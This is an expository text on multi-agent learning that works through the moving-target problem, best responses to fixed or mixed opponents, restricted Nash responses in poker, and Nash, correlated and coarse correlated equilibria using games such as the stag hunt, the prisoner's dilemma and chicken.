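# What an agent should do when the right choice depends on other agents' policies

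## Games, policies and the idea of a target

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that share a world and change their behaviour with experience. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well things went for it. It could be a bidder in an auction, a robot, a firm setting a price or a program that plays cards. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on several parties, have worked on the subject almost since their field began. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) dates the best-known early learning procedure to 1951 and the first proposals for judging such procedures to 1956 and 1957. Computer scientists came to the subject later, mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

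To judge whether an agent is learning, we need to know its *target*, meaning how it should behave. When an agent is alone, its target is easy to define, even if it is hard to find. Other agents make the target harder to define, because the right action may depend on how they behave, and they may be adjusting their behaviour at the same time.

### An agent alone

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example. A corridor has a left, a middle and a right cell. On each step the agent tries to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Moving right from the middle cell is worth V, where V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because the agent either gets the reward at once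 or is still in the middle cell one step later. So V is 0.8/0.82, about 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left cell, and the best plan is to move right from both.

That plan is a *policy*, a rule giving the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each situation. Game theorists call it a *strategy*. The corridor is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a lone learner. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another, and fixed rewards. Littman points out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that every such process has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any starting state, and that at least one of these best policies never changes over time and never randomises. The agent may not know that its moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, and it may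 need thousands of tries to find out. But the best policies are determined before the agent starts and stay the same while it learns, so learning means getting closer to one of them.

Much of machine learning outside reinforcement learning also assumes a fixed target. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Vidal describes the usual task as finding a function that fits a fixed set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the agent should produce. Other learners break that assumption because the output the agent should produce changes as they learn.

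### A second agent

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while a hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 1 if not. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, choosing stag has an expected payoff of 4q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is more than 3 only when q is above two thirds. Stag is therefore the right choice if the partner chooses stag 80 per cent of the time (3.4 against 3), but hare is the right choice if the partner does so 60 per cent of the time (2.8 against 3). The game is the same in both cases, so the correct action is undefined until the partner's policy is specified.

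How well a policy performs can depend so much on the opponent that it makes little sense to rate the policy without saying who the opponent is. Littman trained programs to play a two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One learned by Q-learning, a standard method for lone agents, against an opponent that moved at random. The finished policy won 99.4 per cent of its completed games against a random mover, but only 26.1 per cent against a simple hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a new opponent to beat it, and the policy won no games against that opponent. A second Q-learning program, trained against another learner of the same design, won 99.5 per cent against the random mover, 76.3 per cent against the hand-written player and none against an opponent trained to beat it. Littman attributed its good result against the hand-written player to luck. It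 had happened to learn a defence that suited that opponent perfectly, and in his view a slightly different opponent could have reversed the order of the two programs.

### Games and joint policies

The simplest kind of game is played once. It consists of a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every *joint action*, meaning one action per agent. The agents choose simultaneously, without seeing what the others do. A *joint policy* is one policy for each agent. An agent's expected payoff depends on the joint policy, so it can't be calculated from that agent's policy alone. If both hunters toss a coin between stag and hare, the four joint actions are equally likely and each hunter expects (4 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.75.

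*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent problems by their objectives. A lone agent looks for the policy π that maximises its return, J(π). With several agents, each agent has its own return, which depends on the whole list of policies, π¹ to πᴹ, but it controls only one policy in that list.

In a *repeated game* the agents play the same one-shot game many times and usually see what happened in earlier rounds. They care about the average payoff, or about a sum in which later rounds count for less. A policy can depend on this history. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, one policy is to throw whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw. The number of possible policies becomes enormous because a complete policy gives a throw, or the probability of each throw, for every possible history. With two players, there are 9 possible histories after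 one round and 59,049 after five.

Memory also makes it harder to distinguish having a policy from learning one. Most policies in a repeated game embody a learning rule of some sort, as Shoham and colleagues observe. Suppose a player counts the opponent's past throws and plays whatever beats the most common one. We can say that this player's policy changes over time, from paper this week to scissors next week, or that the player follows one unchanging rule from histories to throws. Both descriptions are correct, but what the opponent should do can depend on which one we use. Assuming that the player's policy stays the same means assuming they go on throwing paper under the first description, and that they go on counting under the second. In what follows, a learner's policy is the thing that changes from round to round, and its *learning rule* is the procedure that changes it.

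A *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, has several states, each with its own table of payoffs. The agents' joint action affects both their immediate payoffs and which state is likely to come next. Littman's soccer game, for example, has a state for every arrangement of the two players and the ball. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state, and a Markov decision process is one with a single agent.

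### The target function

Vidal and Durfee formalised the idea of a target in *The Moving Target Function Problem in Multi-Agent Learning* (1998) and developed it further in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents* (2012). In their model, time runs in discrete steps. At each step, every agent fully observes the state of the world w, and all agents act at once. Each agent then receives a payoff, which its learning algorithm uses to revise its behaviour before the next step. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, D(w), that does not depend on earlier actions.

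Agent i's *decision function*, δᵢᵗ(w), gives the action that i takes in state w at time t. It is i's policy at that moment, under another name. The *target function*, Δᵢᵗ(w), gives the action that i should take. To compute it one needs the decision functions of all the other agents at time t, as well as i's payoffs. In an auction, for instance, nobody can work out the right bid for i in a given situation without knowing what the other bidders will bid in that situation. The *error* of agent i is the probability that the two functions disagree:

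e(δᵢᵗ) = Σ D(w) × Pr[δᵢᵗ(w) ≠ Δᵢᵗ(w)], summed over all states w.

An error of 0 means that the agent always does what it should, and an error of 1 that it never does.

One of their examples is a matching game, in which each of two agents wants to do whatever the other does. Agent i's target function is then simply agent j's decision function. Suppose there are three states and two actions, A and B:

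| State | Probability | What j does | Target for i | What i does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 0.3 | B | B | A |
| 3 | 0.2 | B | B | B |

Agent i goes wrong only in state 2, so its error is 0.3. If j switches to B in state 1, i's error rises to 0.8 even though i's policy hasn't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can likewise change because other agents have updated their policies, even when its own stays the same.

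The agent cannot see its target function because it does not know the other agents' decision functions. It observes only the payoff that follows each of its actions. The target function is therefore useful for measuring the agent's error to someone who can see the whole system, such as a designer or a theorist. An agent can have a large error even if it reasoned well from the payoffs it observed.

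The error is also a crude measure. It counts actions as right or wrong and ignores how bad a mistake is, so a seller whose price is one step below the best one scores the same as a seller who gives the goods away. If two actions are equally good and the function includes only one of them, the other counts as a mistake. The fixed probabilities D(w) also rule out cases in which actions affect what comes next, and Vidal and Durfee concede that a robot's next position plainly depends on its present one. Vidal grants that these restrictions are often too tight for real systems, but defends the framework as a source of insight for designers. That seems fair for their purpose, which is to predict how often learning agents will be wrong.

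A more serious restriction is that the target function is "myopic", in Vidal and Durfee's word. It picks the action with the highest immediate payoff and ignores future encounters. In their model, an action cannot change which state comes up next, so it can affect later encounters only through what other agents learn from it. The myopic target leaves out this effect.

### Two payoff tables

Shoham and colleagues give a game in which the omission matters. We call it the Up-Down game, after the row player's two actions. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

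| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a payoff one higher than Up in either column, so the myopic target is Down whatever the column player does. The column player does better with Left against Down and with Right against Up. If the two meet repeatedly and the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will settle on Left, and the row player will get 2 a round. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player may settle on Right, and the row player will then get 3 a round. By Vidal and Durfee's measure, the row player in the second case has an error of 1, the worst possible, but gets a higher payoff than in the first, so it is unclear whether choosing Up should count as a mistake.

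The other table is the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game of all.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, while two who both cooperate get 3 each. If defecting is the correct choice for each player separately, then two players who both choose correctly do worse than two who both choose incorrectly. Is that a flaw in the standard of correctness, or a fact about the situation the players are in?

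### What to assume about the other agents

The answer depends largely on how the other agents' policies enter the target. One can treat them as fixed facts. If the row player in the Up-Down game is certain to play Down forever, the column player should play Left, and the row player's habit is then a feature of the world, much like the 0.8 in the corridor. Garrido-Merchán shows that fixing everyone else's policy leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, so the target is as definite as it is for a lone agent.

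Other agents' policies can also change over time. Say the row player is learning too, and drifts from Up to Down over a few hundred rounds. The column player's target then changes from Right to Left, and a column player who relies on the early rounds will be responding to a policy the row player no longer uses. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the same problem in rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the right answer to a player who always throws rock, but only until that player starts to adjust. Researchers call this the moving target problem.

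Finally, the others may be reacting to the agent itself. The column player's eventual policy then depends on what the row player does, so the row player's target has to specify how the column player responds rather than a single column policy, fixed or drifting. If the column player comes to answer Up with Right and Down with Left, the row player gets 3 a round in the long run from Up and 2 from Down, even though Down yields one more than Up in any single round against the same column action.

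## The best response to policies that stay fixed

A best response is a policy that earns an agent as much reward as possible while the other agents' policies stay fixed. It is the simplest target to define when other agents are present, because the agent can treat them as part of its environment if their policies never change.

### Folding the others into the world

Suppose we replace the slippery floor in the last section's corridor with a doorkeeper, who decides on every step whether to open the doors between the cells. The agent gets through only if they open. This is now a game with two agents. If the doorkeeper opens the doors 80 per cent of the time and never changes how often, the agent's moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, just as before, and the middle cell is still worth 0.976. If the doorkeeper opens them half the time, V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so the middle cell is worth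 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. In both cases the agent can learn the best plan without knowing that the doorkeeper exists.

The same construction works for any stochastic game. Write π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the agents other than i choose the combination of actions a₋ᵢ in state s. For each state and each action of agent i, we average over everything the others might do:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

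Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here T and rᵢ are the game's transition probabilities and payoffs, which depend on every agent's actions. The averages Tᵢ and Rᵢ depend only on the state and agent i's action, so they define a Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policies of this process are exactly agent i's best responses. Any method that finds an optimal policy for a single agent will therefore find a best response, as long as the other agents' policies don't change.

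There may be many of them. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define the best-response set as

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

meaning all the policies πᵢ that maximise agent i's expected discounted payoff from the game's starting states. The maximum itself is a single number. In the stag hunt, if the partner chooses stag exactly two thirds of the time, stag and hare both earn 3, and so does any way of randomising between them. Best responses can also differ in states that play never reaches. This makes no difference to agent i while the others stay put, but it can matter a great deal if one of them moves. Bergerault and colleagues show this for programs that learn by copying experts who are all best-responding to one another. Such a program can match the experts perfectly in every state they visit and still lose heavily to a player who steers the game somewhere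 the experts never went.

### An opponent with memory

A fixed policy need not be simple. Tit-for-tat, a well-known policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Its actions can change from round to round, but its rule stays the same, so the reduction still works if we include the opponent's memory in the state. Tit-for-tat is either about to cooperate or about to defect, so there are two states, and the agent's own last action determines which one applies.

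Let each round's delay multiply the value of a payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). An agent that always defects gets 5 once and then 1 for ever, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2.

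A cleverer way to defect is to alternate. The agent defects and collects 5, then cooperates and collects 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then repeats. This earns 5 + 5d² + 5d⁴ + …, or 5/(1 − d²), while constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − d). Since 1 − d² = (1 − d)(1 + d), constant cooperation does at least as well when 3(1 + d) ≥ 5, which means d is at least 2/3.

| Policy against tit-for-tat | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.8 |
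|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.21 | 7.81 | 13.89 |

As in any Markov decision process, at least one best policy never changes over time and never randomises, so we need to check only policies of that kind. If such a policy cooperates when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the two cooperate for ever. If it defects, it must either keep defecting or alternate, cooperating in the next round and then defecting again. Alternating does better than always defecting when d is above 1/4. The best response to tit-for-tat is therefore to always defect when d is below 1/4, alternate when d is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate when d is above 2/3.

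The myopic target is defection in both states, however large d is. At d = 0.8, defecting in both states earns 9 when the agent could earn 15. By Vidal and Durfee's measure, the agent that earns 15 has an error of 1. In the Up-Down game, the myopic target went wrong because the column player was learning. Here it goes wrong even though nobody is learning, because the fixed opponent remembers one action.

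Cooperation requires more or less patience depending on how the opponent punishes defection. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Returning to cooperation after defecting therefore gains nothing, and cooperation is a best response when d is at least 1/2. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who sees a program defect at d = 0.4 and cooperate at d = 0.6 may have measured this threshold and learned nothing about the program.

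The same trick works for any opponent with a finite memory, but it multiplies the number of states. With three opponents that each have ten memory states, each state of the world becomes 1,000 states. If the agent can't see its opponents' memory states, it has to infer them from the history of play, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

### Responding to a mixture of policies

Sometimes an agent knows only a probability distribution over the opponent's policies. Suppose that before a repeated prisoner's dilemma with d = 0.8, a hidden coin toss decides whether the opponent will play tit-for-tat or always defect. Constant cooperation earns 15 against tit-for-tat and 0 against constant defection, for an average of 7.5. Constant defection earns 9 or 5, for an average of 7. The agent can do better by adapting after the first round, because the opponent's first action reveals its policy.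 If the agent cooperates first and then continues to cooperate only with tit-for-tat, it earns 15 or 4, for an average of 9.5. The best policy is to defect first, then cooperate from the second round on if the opponent is tit-for-tat and keep defecting otherwise. This earns 14.6 or 5, for an average of 9.8.

So the best response to a mixture may have to depend on history even if the agent knows the odds exactly. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, point out that the opponent's policy is a hidden variable here, and that counting the whole history as the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. (Agents that start without the right odds and revise their beliefs come later.)

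Mixtures matter because they are also a way to train. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which builds up a population of policies for each player:

1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
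3. Apply a mixing rule, which uses the table to give each policy a probability.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 2.

The best response depends on the mixing rule. Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors contains Rock and, more recently, Paper, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, the best response is Scissors. If it weights both equally, Paper earns 1/2 on average, Scissors earns 0 and Rock loses 1/2, so the best response is Paper again. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are PSRO with a particular mixing rule. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which in this game cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors indefinitely. Equal weights give fictitious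 play. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the population, which is a joint policy in which every player is best-responding to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, it stops once all three throws are in the population, because nothing beats an even mixture of them.

No rule for mixing policies is best for every purpose. Lanctot and colleagues worried that policies trained against an equilibrium mixture would be unprepared for parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches, so they gave every policy in the population some minimum probability. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote the mixing rules. It produced one for training, which averages over the solver's successive mixtures, and another for evaluation, which uses only the last mixture.

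Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that for any rule that looks only at payoffs within the current population, as the usual rules do, there are arbitrarily large games in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every available action first. They instead train several candidate policies against different mixtures, estimate how well the population enlarged by each candidate could defend against an outside opponent, and keep the candidate that helps most.

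They measured progress by the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture in the population, where exploitability is roughly how much a best-responding opponent can gain. On 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, their method reduced this to 0.046 after 153.6 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium mixing and 0.132 for the best of the other methods they tried. It had already reached 0.160 after a quarter of the steps. In the tiny game of Kuhn poker, ordinary equilibrium mixing did about as well or slightly better, which makes sense because a small population soon covers most of the game.

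### When the model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the others' policies, or at least how likely each policy is. In practice it usually has a model built from observation, and a best response to a slightly wrong model can be a terrible policy. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) is the classic demonstration. It used seven existing programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each program, the researchers typically recorded about 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. They then played each best response against all the programs.

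The table gives some of their winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. A60 and A80 are programs that were designed to exploit their opponents but turned out badly. The averages cover eight opponents, including the equilibrium player.

| | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2170 | −701 | −142 |
| Best response to A80 | −557 | +1048 | −148 |
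| Approximate equilibrium player | +93 | +41 | +56 |

A60 is a very weak poker program, yet it beat all six best responses that were computed against other programs. The equilibrium player lost to none of the seven programs, but it won only 93 from A60, while a best response to A60 could win 2,170.

Garrido-Merchán holds that modelling opponents as small machines works gradually less well as the opponents differ more from every machine considered, but fails catastrophically if they are learning. The poker results support the first claim only when the model is close to the actual opponent. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one still won 75 from the other, compared with 106 for the correct best response. When the programs were less similar, using a wrong model was usually worse than using no model.

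### What an agent can guarantee

An agent with no trustworthy model can fall back on its *security value*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

max over πᵢ of min over π₋ᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff. In the Up-Down game, Up guarantees the row player only 1 and Down guarantees 2, so the row player's security value is 2. The column player has to randomise to get the best guarantee. Left could earn 0 and so could Right, but playing Left two thirds of the time earns an expected 2/3 against either row.

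In rock-paper-scissors the security value is 0, and throwing each shape with probability one third achieves it. That policy breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who throws Rock every time. To illustrate this drawback, Shoham and colleagues report that people who play this way never win the world championships for human players. Andrew Bergel, a lawyer who won the 2005 event in Toronto, said he tried to "read the minds of my competitors".

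The arithmetic supports Bergel. A random player wins half of all matches, ignoring ties, and so has a 1 in 512 chance of winning a nine-round knockout. Someone who reads opponents well enough to win 60 per cent of matches has a chance of about 1 in 100. But the example doesn't prove much about which policy people ought to use, because humans are bad at randomising and there may have been hardly any truly random players in the field. Shoham and colleagues admit that the example is partly a joke and that tournaments don't quite fit the model of a repeated game. They also expect that two players who played each other for long enough would drift towards random play, especially if both were computer programs.

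### Exploiting opponents safely

An agent can compromise between playing the best response and guaranteeing its security value. It can limit how far its worst case may fall below the security value, then choose the policy within that limit that earns the most against the model. Johanson and colleagues credit this idea to McCracken and Bowling, but say that computing such policies directly was infeasible even for games of moderate size. Their own solution, the *restricted Nash response*, changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most. The agent then plays an equilibrium policy for the modified game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this modified game as two copies of the original, one with the opponent tied to the model and one with the opponent free, with a chance move that only the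 opponent sees choosing between them.

Suppose an agent is playing rock-paper-scissors and its model is that the opponent always throws Rock. For p below 1/3, the agent does best to ignore the model and choose each move with equal probability. For p above 2/3, it should always throw Paper, which wins 1 a round if the model is right but loses 1 a round against Scissors. Between those values, it should throw Paper two thirds of the time and Rock one third. This wins an average of 2/3 a round against Rock and loses at most 1/3 a round on average against any opponent.

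Johanson and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff in poker. When they varied p against models of A80 and another program, winning slightly less against the model greatly reduced how much the policy could lose to other opponents. They also proved that each restricted Nash response is the best reply to the model among all policies with the same worst-case limit. Computing one took less than a day on a single processor of the time.

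The agent's choice of p should depend on how far it trusts its model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) sets p according to the agent's confidence, and measures success by how much the agent wins beyond what equilibrium play would have guaranteed. The possible gain depends on the opponent. In the small game of Leduc hold'em, the poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which learns to exploit weak play, gained the most against reckless bettors and bluffers and almost nothing extra against cautious players. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy, so learning to exploit weak players had not made it very vulnerable to a strong one.

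In poker, an opponent who helps itself hurts the agent. But in the Up-Down game, the column player can hold the row player to 1 after Up only by playing Left and getting 0 instead of 2. A row player who prepares for this worst case is preparing for something the column player has no reason to do. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to games like this, and to games with more than two players, by assuming that each opponent follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise plays a best response.

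## Equilibrium as a target for all agents at once

An agent needs to know the other agents' policies to work out its best response, but if they are also looking for best responses, they need to know its policy first. In the stag hunt, each hunter should choose stag only if the other is likely enough to do the same, so neither can settle on a target before the other has.

The mathematician John Nash broke the circle in 1950 by defining the target for all the agents together. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy π* in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others':

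πᵢ* ∈ BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i.

No agent has to choose first, because equilibrium is a condition on the joint policy as a whole. A joint policy π* meets it if each agent's part of π* is among that agent's best responses to the other agents' parts. Mathematicians call such a solution a *fixed point*.

### Does an equilibrium always exist?

In a small game, we can find the equilibria by checking whether any player would gain by switching actions alone. In the Up-Down game, Up-Right gives the row player 3 and the column player 2. The column player would get 0 by switching to Left, but the row player would get 4 by switching to Down, so Up-Right is not an equilibrium. Down-Right is not one either, because the column player would get 1 instead of 0 by switching to Left. Down-Left gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. It is an equilibrium, because the row player would drop to 1 by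 switching and the column player would drop to 0. It is the only one, even if the players can randomise, because Down always gives the row player one more than Up, and Left is the only best response to Down.

Both players would be better off at Up-Right, just as both prisoners would be better off cooperating. The definition rules out only those gains that one agent could make by moving alone. (Whether a rational agent ought to play its part in such an equilibrium is the next section's question.)

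Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which each player always throws one shape, because at least one of them could do better by switching. If the players can randomise, it has an equilibrium in which both throw each shape a third of the time. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if the agents can randomise.

The stag hunt shows the idea of the proof. Suppose one hunter chooses stag with probability q, and we plot the other's best probability of choosing stag against q. This best response is 0 when q is below 2/3 and 1 when it is above. At exactly 2/3, any probability is a best response, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a gap, so it has to meet the diagonal, where the best response to q is q itself. It meets the diagonal at 0, 2/3 and 1, and the hunters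 are in equilibrium if they both use the same one of these probabilities.

With more agents and actions, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of the picture. The theorem requires that each agent always has a best response, that every mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and that the graph has no gaps, so the limit of a series of best responses is still a best response. The proof doesn't give a method for finding the equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán notes that the search belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard in general.

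### Taking advice from a mediator

In a Nash equilibrium, agents randomise independently, but they can sometimes do better with a shared signal. Garrido-Merchán works through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, for a total payoff of 9. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a total of about 9.33, and they crash one time in nine.

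Suppose that half the time a mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it tells one of them, chosen by a coin toss, to go straight and the other to swerve. Each driver hears only their own instruction. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives a payoff of 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Obeying then gives an expected payoff of (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 14/3, and going straight gives (2/3) × 7 + (1/3) × 0, which is also 14/3. Neither driver can gain by disobeying, and the expected total payoff is 10.5.

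The plan depends on neither driver knowing what the other was told. If a driver knew that both had been told to swerve, going straight would give that driver a payoff of 7 instead of 6.

A *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a distribution σ over joint actions such that an agent told only its own part gains nothing by doing something else. Formally, for every agent i and every rule φ that replaces each recommended action with some action,

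E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where the joint action a is drawn from σ. The mediator needn't be a person. Two programs that read the same random number before they act can use it in the same way.

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no agent gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing which action it is told to take. This is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks a shape uniformly at random and tells both players to throw it. If both obey, they always tie and earn 0. If one player instead commits in advance to any single shape, that player wins, loses and ties equally often, and still earns 0 on average. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to throw Rock knows the other was told the same and can win by throwing Paper.

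Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two weaker kinds are much easier to compute, because each is defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. Learning agents that keep their regret low also end up at one or the other, as a later section explains. But these equilibria are demanding to carry out, because the agents need a common signal while they play, and following it is a good idea only if the others do too.

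### Why zero-sum games are easier

An equilibrium is a target for all agents at once, so it isn't obvious how it helps a single agent that controls only its own policy and doesn't know what the others intend.

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is very useful. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in these games

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂).

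The left side is player 1's security value. The right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. The two are equal, and we call this number the value of the game, v. Any equilibrium policy for player 1 earns at least v against every opponent.

It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent is playing. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Playing x guarantees player 1 at least v, and playing y′ holds player 1 to at most v. When x is played against y′, player 1 therefore gets exactly v and neither player can gain by switching, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. This means an agent can follow the advice to play an equilibrium policy on its own. This is why the approximate equilibrium player in the last section's poker experiment could compete with programs it had no information about.

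In a two-player zero-sum game, we can measure how far a policy falls short by its *exploitability*, which is the value of the game minus the policy's expected payoff against the opponent that does best against it. Always throwing Rock has an exploitability of 1, the last section's mixture of two thirds Paper and one third Rock has 1/3, and an equilibrium policy has 0.

For other games, researchers often add up what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This sum measures distance from equilibrium, not the quality of the outcome. In the Up-Down game, it is 1 for Up-Right, where only the row player could gain, and 0 for Down-Left, although both players prefer Up-Right.

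### Too many equilibria

The battle of the sexes shows what goes wrong outside zero-sum games. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to go to the opera, and another for both to go to the football. If the row player goes to the opera and the column player goes to the football, each is following an equilibrium policy, but they both get 0.

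There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the row player chooses Opera with probability p, the column player expects p from Opera and 2(1 − p) from Football. These are equal when p is 2/3. By the same reasoning, the column player chooses Football with probability 2/3. They make different choices 5/9 of the time and expect only 2/3 each, which is less than either would get at the pure equilibrium they like less.

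The mixed equilibrium policy isn't safe either, because the row player expects only 1/3 if the column player always chooses Football. The row player's security policy is to choose Opera a third of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the column player does. The equilibrium policy has the same expected payoff when the column player also plays its equilibrium policy, but doesn't guarantee it.

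Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing among equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt this is Stag-Stag, where both hunters get 4 instead of the 3 they get in Hare-Hare. *Risk dominance* favours the equilibrium that is safer when an agent is unsure what its partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium where both agents choose the action that is best against a partner equally likely to choose either. Stag then has an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and hare has 3, so Hare-Hare is risk-dominant.

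The two rules disagree here, and both are reasonable. Two hunters who trust each other to choose stag should choose it, but each must think the other is more than twice as likely to choose stag as hare. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance picks an equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. Each pure equilibrium is better for one player, so neither is payoff-dominant. The usual test of risk dominance in asymmetric games multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone. The product is 2 for both the opera (2 × 1) and the football (1 × 2), so they tie. If both players could see a coin toss, they could let it decide and expect 1.5 each, but they would first have to agree to do so.

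People can often coordinate without an agreement because one option stands out. Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. All 100 equilibria have the same payoff, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. This convergence depends on how the options look to people who share a background, not on the payoffs.

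### Partners who have never met

An agent may have to coordinate with a stranger when there are no meaningful labels to rely on. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called this problem *zero-shot coordination*. Several designers build agents separately, and the agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The designers may agree in advance on a general learning rule, but not on how to play any particular game.

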